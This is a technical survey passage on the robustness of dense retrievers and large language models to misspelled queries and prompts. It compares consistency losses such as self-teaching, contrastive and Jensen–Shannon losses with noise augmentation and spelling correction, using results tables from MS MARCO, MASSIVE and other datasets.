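The usual measure is MRR@10. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second and so on, and 0 if the top ten contain no relevant passage. The scores below are averages over all queries, multiplied by 100. With one typo per query, the BERT retriever's score dropped from 32.5 to 13.6, and keyword search's dropped from 18.7 to 9.5.

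### Self-teaching with passages as classes

Let $p_i$ be the probability of candidate passage $i$ for the clean query, and $q_i$ its probability for the misspelled copy. Zhuang and Zuccon's self-teaching minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}} = -\ln p_{+} + \sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_+$ is the probability of the labelled passage. The second term is KL(q‖p), with a stop-gradient on the clean side, which they found made training more stable and the results slightly better.

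Self-teaching follows the replacing design because it has no task loss on misspelled queries. Its divergence puts the prediction for the misspelled query first, whereas Namysl and colleagues put the clean prediction first. The penalty is therefore largest when a typo moves irrelevant passages to the top of the ranking.

On misspelled queries, augmentation raised the BERT retriever's score from 13.6 to 21.5, and self-teaching raised it to 22.8. With the character-based encoder CharacterBERT, the score rose from 15.9 to 25.1 with augmentation and to 26.3 with self-teaching. Scores on clean queries stayed between 32.5 and 33.1. Self-teaching's lead over augmentation was statistically significant for BERT, but for CharacterBERT it was significant only on a second measure, the share of relevant passages found in the first 1,000 results.

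The comparison slightly favours self-teaching, which trains on both the clean and misspelled versions of each query at every step. Augmentation swaps in the misspelled version only with a set probability, so it trains on fewer misspelled queries in the same number of steps.

### Dual self-teaching

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, extend the method in two ways. They generate 40 misspelled copies of each query instead of one and average the divergence over them. They also rank in the opposite direction, using a softmax over the queries in the batch to estimate which query belongs to a given passage. Their loss is

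$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DST}} = (1-\beta)\big[(1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}_0^{P} + \gamma\mathcal{L}_0^{Q}\big] + \beta\big[(1-\sigma)\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{P} + \sigma\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{Q}\big].$$

The terms marked $P$ rank passages for a query, and those marked $Q$ rank queries for a passage. Both task losses $\mathcal{L}_0$ use only clean queries. Ranking queries for a passage should push apart queries that belong to different passages, so that a misspelled query stays closer to its clean original than to a query for another passage.

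Tasawong and colleagues retrained the earlier methods in the same settings. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO.

| Training | BERT: clean | BERT: misspelled | CharacterBERT: clean | CharacterBERT: misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 33.1 | 14.3 | 32.1 | 16.2 |
| Noise augmentation | 33.4 | 22.7 | 32.6 | 25.8 |
| Augmentation and contrastive loss | 33.5 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 26.3 |
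| Self-teaching | 33.3 | 23.7 | 33.2 | 27.4 |
| Dual self-teaching | 33.6 | 26.0 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

None of the methods lowered the score on clean queries. With BERT, augmentation closed 45% of the gap in score between misspelled and clean queries, self-teaching 50% and dual self-teaching 62%. Self-teaching beat augmentation by 1.0 and 1.6 points, close to the 1.3 and 1.2 points that Zhuang and Zuccon found. This agreement matters because the significance tests account for variation between queries but not between training runs.

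Dual self-teaching's larger lead has several causes. Tasawong and colleagues also trained BERT with parts of the loss removed, so readers can build up the full method one step at a time.

| Training with BERT | Misspelled queries | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 14.3 | |
| Noise augmentation | 22.7 | +8.4 |
| Self-teaching instead of augmentation | 23.7 | +1.0 |
| 40 misspellings per query instead of one | 24.9 | +1.2 |
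| Task loss for ranking queries, on clean text | 25.7 | +0.8 |
| Consistency loss for ranking queries | 26.0 | +0.3 |

The consistency terms account for about 1.3 points of the 3.3-point gap between augmentation and dual self-teaching, although the shares would differ somewhat if the steps came in another order. Another 1.2 points come from additional misspellings, which might help augmentation too. In the linear theory, extra copies help augmentation more than they help consistency training. Tasawong and colleagues did not test augmentation with 40 misspellings per query, so the 3.3-point gap is not a fair measure of what the consistency loss adds. They also tuned the loss weights for their own method and describe no similar tuning for the others.

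Changing the encoder made more difference than switching to self-teaching. Replacing BERT with CharacterBERT added 3.1 points under augmentation, 3.7 under self-teaching and 2.8 under dual self-teaching. Using more misspellings per query added fairly little training time. Dual self-teaching took 18 hours with one misspelling per query, 23 hours with 20 and 31 hours with 40, and the score on misspelled queries stopped improving at 20.

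All these typos are artificial. Zhuang and Zuccon also tested real ones, taking 60 misspelled queries from a search log and having the retrieved passages judged for relevance. They used nDCG@10, which scores the top ten passages by their relevance and position. On a scale of 0 to 100, self-teaching beat augmentation by 2.5 points with BERT and 3.0 with CharacterBERT, but neither difference was significant. Tasawong and colleagues found augmentation 0.6 points ahead with BERT and self-teaching 5.5 points ahead with CharacterBERT. Sixty queries are too few to decide between methods that perform so similarly.

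### Contrastive losses on the query vectors

Self-teaching compares how the clean and misspelled versions of a query rank passages. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* instead compares their vectors, using a contrastive loss with the two versions as a positive pair. It tests this loss and data augmentation separately and together. The table gives MRR@10 for MS MARCO and, for Natural Questions (a collection of Google queries), the percentage of questions whose answer appears in at least one of the top five passages.

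| Training | MS MARCO: clean | MS MARCO: random typos | MS MARCO: typos in key words | Natural Questions: random typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 28.1 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 49.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 29.0 | 19.4 | 12.4 | 55.5 |
| Noise augmentation | 28.3 | 22.0 | 16.5 | 60.7 |
| Both | 29.1 | 22.8 | 17.6 | 62.1 |

The key words are those the question shares with the relevant passage, typically names. The contrastive loss did clearly worse than augmentation when used in its place. Adding the loss to augmentation raised the scores on misspelled questions by 0.8 to 1.4 points, and these gains were significant.

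However, the experiment changes two things at once. Under augmentation alone, each training step uses either the clean question or a misspelled one, with equal probability. The combined method applies the task loss to both versions at every step and adds the contrastive loss. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional task loss, and training a model with both task losses but no contrastive loss would show how much.

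The combined method's lead grew as the misspelled word became rarer in the training questions. This fits the theoretical argument that consistency losses help most with misspellings that appear in few labelled examples. The combined method also did better than deleting the misspelled words from the question, so the model had learned to recover some of their meaning.

In a later study, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, use up to 40 misspellings of a query as positives at the same time. They average the contrastive loss over the set $X^+$ of positives:

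$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{\tilde x\in X^+}\ln\frac{e^{s(a,\tilde x)}}{e^{s(a,\tilde x)}+\sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the item to be matched, either a clean query or a passage, and each $n$ is another query. The researchers applied this change to three methods and tested them with BERT on misspelled MS MARCO queries. BERT trained only on clean queries scored 14.0 on this test.

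| Method | One positive | Several positives |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss between queries | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Task loss for ranking queries | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Dual self-teaching | 25.9 | 26.1 |

The increase from 14.0 to 21.3 comes from noise augmentation, so it is not strong support for the contrastive loss. With one positive, this method trained only on clean queries. With several positives, the passage's label also applies to the misspelled queries, so the added term is a task loss on misspelled queries in the passage-to-query direction.

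Adding the same labelled term to dual self-teaching raised MRR@10 by only 0.2 points, which was not a significant improvement. This suggests that the label on the noisy text adds little once the model learns from its own ranking for the clean query. Most experiments instead test whether a consistency loss adds anything once the noisy text has a label.

### Why might a ranking be a better target than a label?

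MS MARCO has an average of one labelled passage per query, but many more may be relevant. For the 60 queries with real typos, assessors judged about 64 passages per query and found about 14 relevant. An unlabelled relevant passage is quite likely to be among the candidates, because seven of them come from the top 200 results of a keyword search. The noisy task loss then treats that passage as a wrong answer, while the model's ranking for the clean query can still give it a high probability.

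Suppose there are three candidates. Passage A has the label, B is also relevant but has no label, and C is irrelevant. The gradient of KL(q‖p) on the noisy score of passage $k$ is

$$q_k\left(\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right),$$

and that of the noisy task loss is $q_k - y_k$, as before.

| Passage | Clean query | Misspelled query | Gradient of noisy task loss | Gradient of self-teaching |
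|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (labelled) | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.28 |
| B (relevant, no label) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| C (irrelevant) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Training moves against the gradient, so both losses raise A and lower C. The noisy task loss lowers B, while self-teaching raises it. The two targets hardly differ in classification once the model is well trained, but in search the clean prediction can remain spread over several good passages, so the choice of target matters more.

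The weak contrastive results fit this explanation. A contrastive loss between queries contains no information about which passages are relevant, and it did worse than augmentation when used in its place, while self-teaching did better. But the other questions in a batch may also be too easy to tell apart, which would leave the loss with little to correct.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, the model learns to rank clean queries from the same sparse labels, and the task loss on the clean query also pushes B down. Self-teaching can only pass on what the model has learned or retained from pretraining despite that pressure. Second, MRR@10 on MS MARCO gives no credit for ranking an unlabelled passage well. If better ranking of unlabelled passages were self-teaching's main advantage, its lead over augmentation should be larger on queries with thorough relevance judgements.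 Zhuang and Zuccon tested 97 such queries, with over 200 judged passages each on average. Self-teaching improved on augmentation by 2% to 6% in nDCG@10, compared with 5% to 6% in MRR@10 on the ordinary MS MARCO queries. The leads on the 97 queries were not significant, so they neither confirm the explanation nor rule it out.

Self-teaching's lead may also come from the small number of noisy copies. Tasawong and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps with 16 queries each, or about six passes through their 400,000 training queries, so augmentation had at most a few misspellings of each query to learn from. Under the linear theory, consistency training has the advantage in that situation. Training on queries with many labelled passages would help to separate this explanation from sparse labels. If sparse labels are the cause, self-teaching's lead should shrink.

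### Speech errors and spelling correction

A retriever may also receive errors that its training did not include. In *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) had a computer voice read out the MS MARCO queries and a speech recogniser transcribe them, which produced errors such as "retting football club" for "reading football club".

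| Training | Clean queries | Speech transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, clean queries only | 28.7 | 12.1 |
| BERT, augmentation with typos | 29.1 | 13.0 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching with typos | 32.5 | 16.4 |
| BERT, augmentation with speech errors | 29.1 | 18.4 |

CharacterBERT with self-teaching performed better on the unfamiliar errors than BERT with typo augmentation. But it also performed better on clean queries and used a different encoder and training setup, so the self-teaching loss may explain little of its advantage. Plain augmentation with the right kind of noise outperformed both, as in the translation experiments with speech transcripts.

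A search engine can also correct the query before encoding it. Zhuang and Zuccon used Microsoft's commercial spelling checker to correct queries for a BERT retriever trained only on clean queries. On misspelled MS MARCO queries, this combination scored 30.3, compared with 26.3 for CharacterBERT with self-teaching. The gap was much larger on the real typos, with nDCG@10 scores of 71.6 and 47.3. Microsoft's checker draws on far more data than the retrievers, including records of how people use search engines. A simple rule-based checker scored only 23.1 on the misspelled MS MARCO queries. It also lowered the score on clean queries from 32.5 to 27.6 by changing words that were already right.

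### Newer retrievers

Many current retrievers build on large language models instead of BERT. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested published models on queries in which Zhuang and Zuccon's typo generators had misspelled one word. On MS MARCO, the nDCG@10 of Contriever, an older BERT-style model, fell by about 42%. Three general-purpose retrievers based on language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost only 6% to 12%. For comparison, CharacterBERT with dual self-teaching lost 13% of its MRR@10. The measures differ, but some newer models seem to be about as robust as the best typo-trained models of 2023.

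The researchers suggest that pretraining on noisy web text may be responsible, but they have not shown this. It can't be the whole explanation, because ReasonEmbed also builds on a Qwen3 model and lost about 27%. ReasonEmbed is specialised for queries that require reasoning, so later training can evidently weaken any robustness a model has gained.

They also found that models whose text vectors were spread more evenly in direction tended to be more robust to surface changes such as typos. But adding a loss that encouraged this spread did not consistently improve robustness. Contrastive training also pushes vectors apart, so given this result, we should not assume that this effect is what makes a model robust.

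*When Claims Evolve* (2025) found a similar difference between models that match misspelled claims to fact-checks. Typos lowered the retrieval score of a small sentence encoder by 8.2 to 13.6 points, but lowered the score of a retriever based on the language model Mistral by less than one point.

However, older retrievers are still in use, and their errors can affect systems built on them. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested a language model that decides when to look up passages with Contriever before answering. Spelling errors in the questions cut its accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on one collection and from 27.6% to 17.6% on another. The language model also receives the misspelled question, so the retriever probably did not cause the whole loss.

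If a newer retriever loses only a tenth of its score to typos, a consistency loss can add little. Suppose such a model scores 50 on clean queries and 45 on misspelled ones. With BERT, dual self-teaching closed 17 percentage points more of the gap between clean and misspelled scores than augmentation did, partly because of the extra misspellings. The same advantage would be worth less than one point here.

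*Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (2026) describes a production model trained with a consistency loss. Training combines the ordinary loss for matching queries to catalogue items with one that aligns misspelled or reworded queries with their corrected versions. The pairs come from search sessions in which a user's first query failed and a revised one succeeded, so the model learns from its own users' mistakes and Apple's engineers don't need a typo generator.

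## Does consistency training help large language models with misspelled prompts?

The evidence for large language models is less direct than for search. The experiments below that compare a consistency loss with noise augmentation change the prompt in ways other than adding typos. The closest experiment used sound-alike words, synonyms and paraphrases. Adding a consistency loss made the model more robust in all 18 tests, but augmentation accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement. A later retest on other models found no reliable benefit.

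### Why long answers are harder to compare

Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list, a large language model writes its answer one token at a time and can word the same correct answer in different ways. Asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model might write "No, Canberra is" after the clean prompt and "No, the capital is Canberra" after a misspelled one. A loss that required identical text would penalise this harmless difference.

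Small differences also spread, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the model picks the same next token for the clean and misspelled prompts 99% of the time, as long as the two answers have been identical so far. Then 100-token answers will match completely in 37% of cases, and 300-token answers in only 5%.

Training methods therefore usually give the model the same reference answer after both prompts, as in translation, and compare its predictions for each next token. Averaging over these tokens can hide a serious difference. Suppose the reference answer has 50 tokens and starts with "No". After the clean prompt, the model gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%, and after the misspelled prompt it does the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for this token is 0.37. But once the reference answer has supplied "No", the model may make the same predictions for the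 other 49 tokens after either prompt, so the average divergence is only 0.007. If the model wrote its own answers, it would usually give opposite answers to the two prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) considers such averages optimistic for this reason, and also compares the predictions for the first token of the answer.

### Four places for the loss

Researchers have used at least four parts of the model's behaviour to enforce or measure consistency:

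- **Answer options.** If a question has fixed options, a program can score each one by the probability that the model gives to its tokens. A softmax over the scores then gives one distribution, as in a classifier. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use such scores to find the answer that most versions of a prompt agree on.
- **Next-token predictions.** Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, compare the predictions at each position of the reference answer.
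- **Segments of the answer.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, divide the reference answer at punctuation marks and compare the average hidden state of each segment.
- **Hidden states of the prompt.** Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compare the middle layer's representations of a clean and an altered instruction.

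As in translation, only a loss on the prompt itself has to compare sequences of different lengths.

A change in the prompt can alter what a model would write even when the model still scores the right answer option slightly above the others. When Sadrieh tested how models ranked given options, most training methods were statistically indistinguishable on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The methods differed more when the models had to write their own answers.

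The table shows which of these studies used character typos and which compared the consistency loss to training on the same altered prompts with their true labels.

| Study | Models | Typos in training | Typos in testing | Compared with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiang and colleagues | LLaMA (7 billion parameters) | No | No | Yes |
| Sadrieh | Llama 3 and Qwen3 (0.6 to 8 billion) | No | No | Yes |
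| Hejabi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | No | No | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Llama 3 (8 billion), Flan-T5 Large | Probably some | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | BART, T5, Mistral (7 billion) | Probably | Yes | No |

### The closest comparison with augmentation

Qiang and colleagues trained LLaMA to interpret requests to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to write the user's intent (setting an alarm) and label the details, called slots ("five am" is a time and "this week" a date). They first trained the model on clean requests for five passes, then for two more with the loss

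$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_0(x,y) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_0(\tilde x,y) + \lambda_3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{JS}(p_j,q_j),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the predictions for token $j$ after the clean and the altered request. This is the adding design. They call the method Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning.

A paraphrase can change the number of words to label, so for paraphrases the method averages the predictions over all tokens of each answer and compares the two averages. Averaging discards the order of the predictions. If the model swapped its predictions for the two slots, labelling "five am" as a date and "this week" as a time, the average would stay the same and the consistency loss would be zero.

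The next table shows how much intent accuracy and slot F1 fell on altered requests, relative to the same model's scores on clean ones. The requests come from MASSIVE, a dataset with 11,514 English training examples.

| Training | Sound-alikes: intent | Sound-alikes: slots | Synonyms: intent | Synonyms: slots | Paraphrases: intent | Paraphrases: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean requests only | 16.7% | 40.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 16.1% |
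| Consistency loss (replacing) | 15.7% | 32.8% | 12.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Augmentation, 3,000 to 6,000 copies | 9.0% | 18.4% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Augmentation, about 50,000 copies | 9.0% | 19.7% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Augmentation with 3,000 to 6,000 copies, and consistency loss (adding) | 8.7% | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 6.4% |

The consistency loss was a poor replacement for the label. It cut the average drop only from 17.6% to 15.2%, while augmentation with the same number of copies cut it to 8.8%. Combining the two cut it to 6.6% and beat equal-sized augmentation in every column. The combination also won in all 12 tests on two other collections of requests, ATIS and SNIPS. Over all 18 tests, augmentation lowered the average drop from 13.8% to 6.5%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 4.7%.

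The paper's main claim is that the method beats augmentation with a tenth of the extra data. In the MASSIVE results, the method beat 50,000-copy augmentation in four columns, tied in one and lost in one. But on sound-alikes, augmentation with 50,000 copies worked no better than with 3,000, so the larger set is not always a stronger baseline, and the equal-sized comparison is a better test of the loss.

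The size of the benefit is uncertain. Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights for each collection but don't describe comparable tuning for augmentation. They also report only relative drops for the trained models, and a relative drop can shrink because the score on clean text has fallen. They don't report variation between runs, although improvement in all 18 comparisons is unlikely to be chance.

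The linear theory may explain this success, because it favours consistency training when there are few altered copies. The model had at most one altered copy of each request and trained on it for only two passes. If so, more copies should remove the advantage. This happened for slots in paraphrased requests, but not for sound-alikes.

None of the three kinds of alteration is a typing error, but some of the sound-alikes look like misspellings, such as "aul" for "all" and "wynn" for "when". In one example, "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", and the model interpreted it as a question about an email contact named "mi moore". So the sound-alike results are probably the best guide to typos. On MASSIVE, the drop was 3.0 points smaller for slots with the consistency loss than with augmentation of the same size, but only 0.2 points smaller for intents.

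### A retest on tasks that the models had not seen

Sadrieh tested the same kind of loss on a broader problem: changes in the prompt template, the wording that surrounds an example and tells the model what to do. He trained four models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others, whose tasks did not appear in training. The baseline trained on several templates per data set with the ordinary task loss, which is augmentation with different wordings.

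The results depended on the model. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Jensen–Shannon loss gave the best results on every measure. On both Qwen models, it did worse than training on a single template, and the answers to the same question varied more between templates than with any other method. Plain training on several templates, shuffled at random, scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than single-template training on all four models. (The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer appears in the same order in the model's answer.)

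When Sadrieh tested the models on new examples of the training tasks, with familiar templates, the consistency loss came closer to the other methods but generally trailed plain training on several templates. He concludes that the consistency learned in training did not transfer to new tasks. This could help explain why his results differ from those of Qiang and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same task. If so, the loss is more promising for a voice assistant with fixed functions than for a general-purpose chatbot.

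Tuning may also have contributed. Sadrieh chose the weight of the consistency loss using the smallest Llama model and applied it to all four models, although he set the learning rate separately for each. In the earlier study, the weights needed tuning for each collection, so a different weight might have worked better on Qwen.

The thesis also covers CoIN, a contrastive method that makes a model's hidden states more similar for different wordings of the same example. CoIN was more stable across models, but simpler training on several templates always matched or beat it. Hejabi and colleagues report that CoIN's developers trained on paraphrases, tested on typos and other changes, and found an average accuracy gain of 2.5% over continued instruction tuning. Some of what a model learns from paraphrases may therefore help with typos, but the average covers several kinds of change, so it doesn't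 show how much.

### Letting the model vote on its own answers

Flip-Flop Consistency needs no labeled data. Hejabi and colleagues put each question into 4 to 15 templates and have the model answer every version. If the model gives the same answer to more than half of the versions, that answer becomes the training label for all of them. Otherwise, the program skips the question. This part of the method resembles augmentation, but it is also a form of self-teaching because the label comes from a majority vote of the model's own answers.

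The method then adds two consistency losses. The first pulls together the predictions of the versions that chose the majority answer most confidently. The second pulls the predictions of the remaining versions towards the average of that group. The confident group serves as the teacher, whereas most typo experiments use the prediction for the clean text.

The table shows the average change from the untrained Qwen model over 11 classification data sets. Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. Swarm distillation, an earlier method, uses only a divergence between pairs of predictions.

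| Training | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Majority label only | +8.4 | +11.7 |
| Majority label and consistency losses | +8.9 | +11.6 |

Almost all of the improvement came from training every version on the same label. The consistency losses added about half a point to F1 and nothing to agreement. With Llama, the full method raised F1 by 8.0 points and agreement by 14.2, but the researchers did not test training that model on the majority label alone.

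WiC, a data set that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, also illustrates the wrong-teacher problem. Qwen's agreement on it rose from 85% to 87%, but its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Hejabi and colleagues found that the majority vote was least reliable on this data set.

Neither training nor testing used character edits. A version for typos could use a vote over the model's answers to several misspelled copies as the target, but when a clean prompt is available, the model's answer to it is probably a better target. Voting makes more sense for templates, since none of them is the correct original.

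### Aligning the prompt or correcting it

Agrawal and colleagues tested typos only in the instruction, such as "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text", and kept the text to be classified clean. They used three classification tasks with six instructions per task, and used a search program to look for the edits that did the most damage. One set of tests changed letters, and another replaced whole words.

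Representation alignment trained the models to reduce the cosine distance between the middle-layer representations of a clean instruction and its altered copy. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The 2,900 training pairs came from AdvGLUE and PromptBench, two collections of altered text. PromptBench's alterations include character edits.

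This objective has neither a task loss nor negative examples to prevent collapse, but accuracy with clean instructions hardly changed.

The researchers compared alignment with several other defences. In self-correction, the model receives a few examples of repaired instructions and rewrites the damaged instruction before using it. Ensembling runs the model with several rewritten instructions and takes a majority vote of its answers. Perplexity smoothing replaces important words with alternatives that a language model finds more predictable. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over models and tasks.

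| Defence | Changed letters | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| Ensembling | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Self-correction, up to five rounds | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-correction, up to five rounds, after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Alignment removed 31% of the damage from changed letters, while self-correction removed 79% without training. On replaced words, alignment did slightly better than self-correction did without fine-tuning. This is plausible, because a model can often work out the correct spelling from the remaining letters, but a replaced word gives fewer clues to the original. Fine-tuning the model to correct instructions helped with replaced words but made the model worse at repairing changed letters.

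Agrawal and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on misspelled instructions with the correct task labels, so their results do not show whether alignment is better than noise augmentation. They do show that a consistency loss should also be compared with correction, because repairing the input first can work better than training a model to tolerate errors, as it did with the commercial spelling checker in search. An application that reuses an instruction thousands of times can correct it once, but a chatbot would need at least one extra model call for every new prompt.

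### Concentrating on the part of the answer that changes

A typo may change one name or number in a summary and leave the rest intact. An average over the whole answer gives such a change little weight, as in the example with "Yes" and "No". Li and colleagues therefore compute a drift $d_u$ for each segment $u$, based on the cosine distance between the average hidden states after the clean and the altered prompt. For $U$ segments, their consistency loss is

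$$\bar d + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(e^{\beta d_1}+\dots+e^{\beta d_U}\big).$$

The first term, $\bar d$, is the average drift. The second is a smooth approximation of the largest drift, and a higher $\beta$ makes the approximation closer. With $\beta = 10$, three segments that each drift by 0.18 give a loss of 0.47. If two segments drift by 0.02 and one by 0.5, the average is still 0.18 but the loss rises to 0.68.

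A matching procedure pairs the segments in case the altered prompt changes their order or length. This matching should matter little in training, because the model processes the same reference answer after both prompts and the segments already correspond. The full objective also includes the task loss and a penalty on large LoRA updates, so any benefit may come partly from changing the model less.

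The researchers tested the method on summaries of news articles and medical papers. They list typographical noise among the alterations the training method can use. Their typo test swaps characters within words and deletes some words, so it does not measure typos alone. The table gives the size of the relative change in ROUGE-L on this test.

| Model and texts | R3F | SMART | Segment-level method |
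|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 9.5% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| BART, XSum news | 3.2% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| T5, medical papers | 12.7% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Mistral, medical papers | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.0% |

R3F and SMART are older consistency methods that compare whole outputs. The segment-level method had the smallest change in two settings and the largest in the other two, so the table does not show a general advantage on typos. There is also no comparison with ordinary training on the altered articles.

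The methods rank differently when compared by the similarity between the two summaries. In the typo test with T5, less than 8% of the summary's wording changed under the segment-level method, far less than under R3F or SMART, but ROUGE-L changed by almost a third. Li and colleagues suggest that valid rewording may explain part of the loss in this setting. This explanation is hard to reconcile with so little change in wording, unless the changes mostly affected words that the summary shared with the reference.

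The paper's most striking result is for BART on CNN/DailyMail, where it reports an average ROUGE-L change of 0.12% over typos, synonyms and paraphrases, 81% less than for SMART. But the three changes listed in the paper average 0.26%, which would make the reduction about 60%. The 0.12% figure fits a calculation in which increases on two tests offset a decrease on the third.

### How much typo sensitivity is left to remove?

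The possible benefit depends on the task. In the MulTypo tests, performance dropped most in mathematics, perhaps because an early misreading affects every later step of a long calculation. In the 2026 evaluations, the average drop ranged from small for the intent classifier Jev to large for a language model that looks up passages.

Some of the accuracy lost to misspellings may be impossible to recover. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) misspell 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science and reasoning. In one of their examples, "when" becomes "which", a correctly spelled word with a different function. At the higher rates, accuracy reflects missing information as well as sensitivity to spelling. The answer options stay clean, which may help a model guess what the question meant.

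By a rough calculation, a consistency loss might contribute a gain of 0.7% to 2.0% of the clean score. This assumes that further training removes the entire drop that one typo per ten words caused in the MulTypo tests (3.7% to 9.9%), and that the consistency loss accounts for a fifth of the improvement, as in the experiments of Qiang and colleagues. The share could be different for typos, and complete recovery is unlikely. In the Qwen experiments of Tao and colleagues, noisy fine-tuning alone did not help consistently at moderate noise rates. All the consistency methods in this section were tested on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models tend to lose less to typos.
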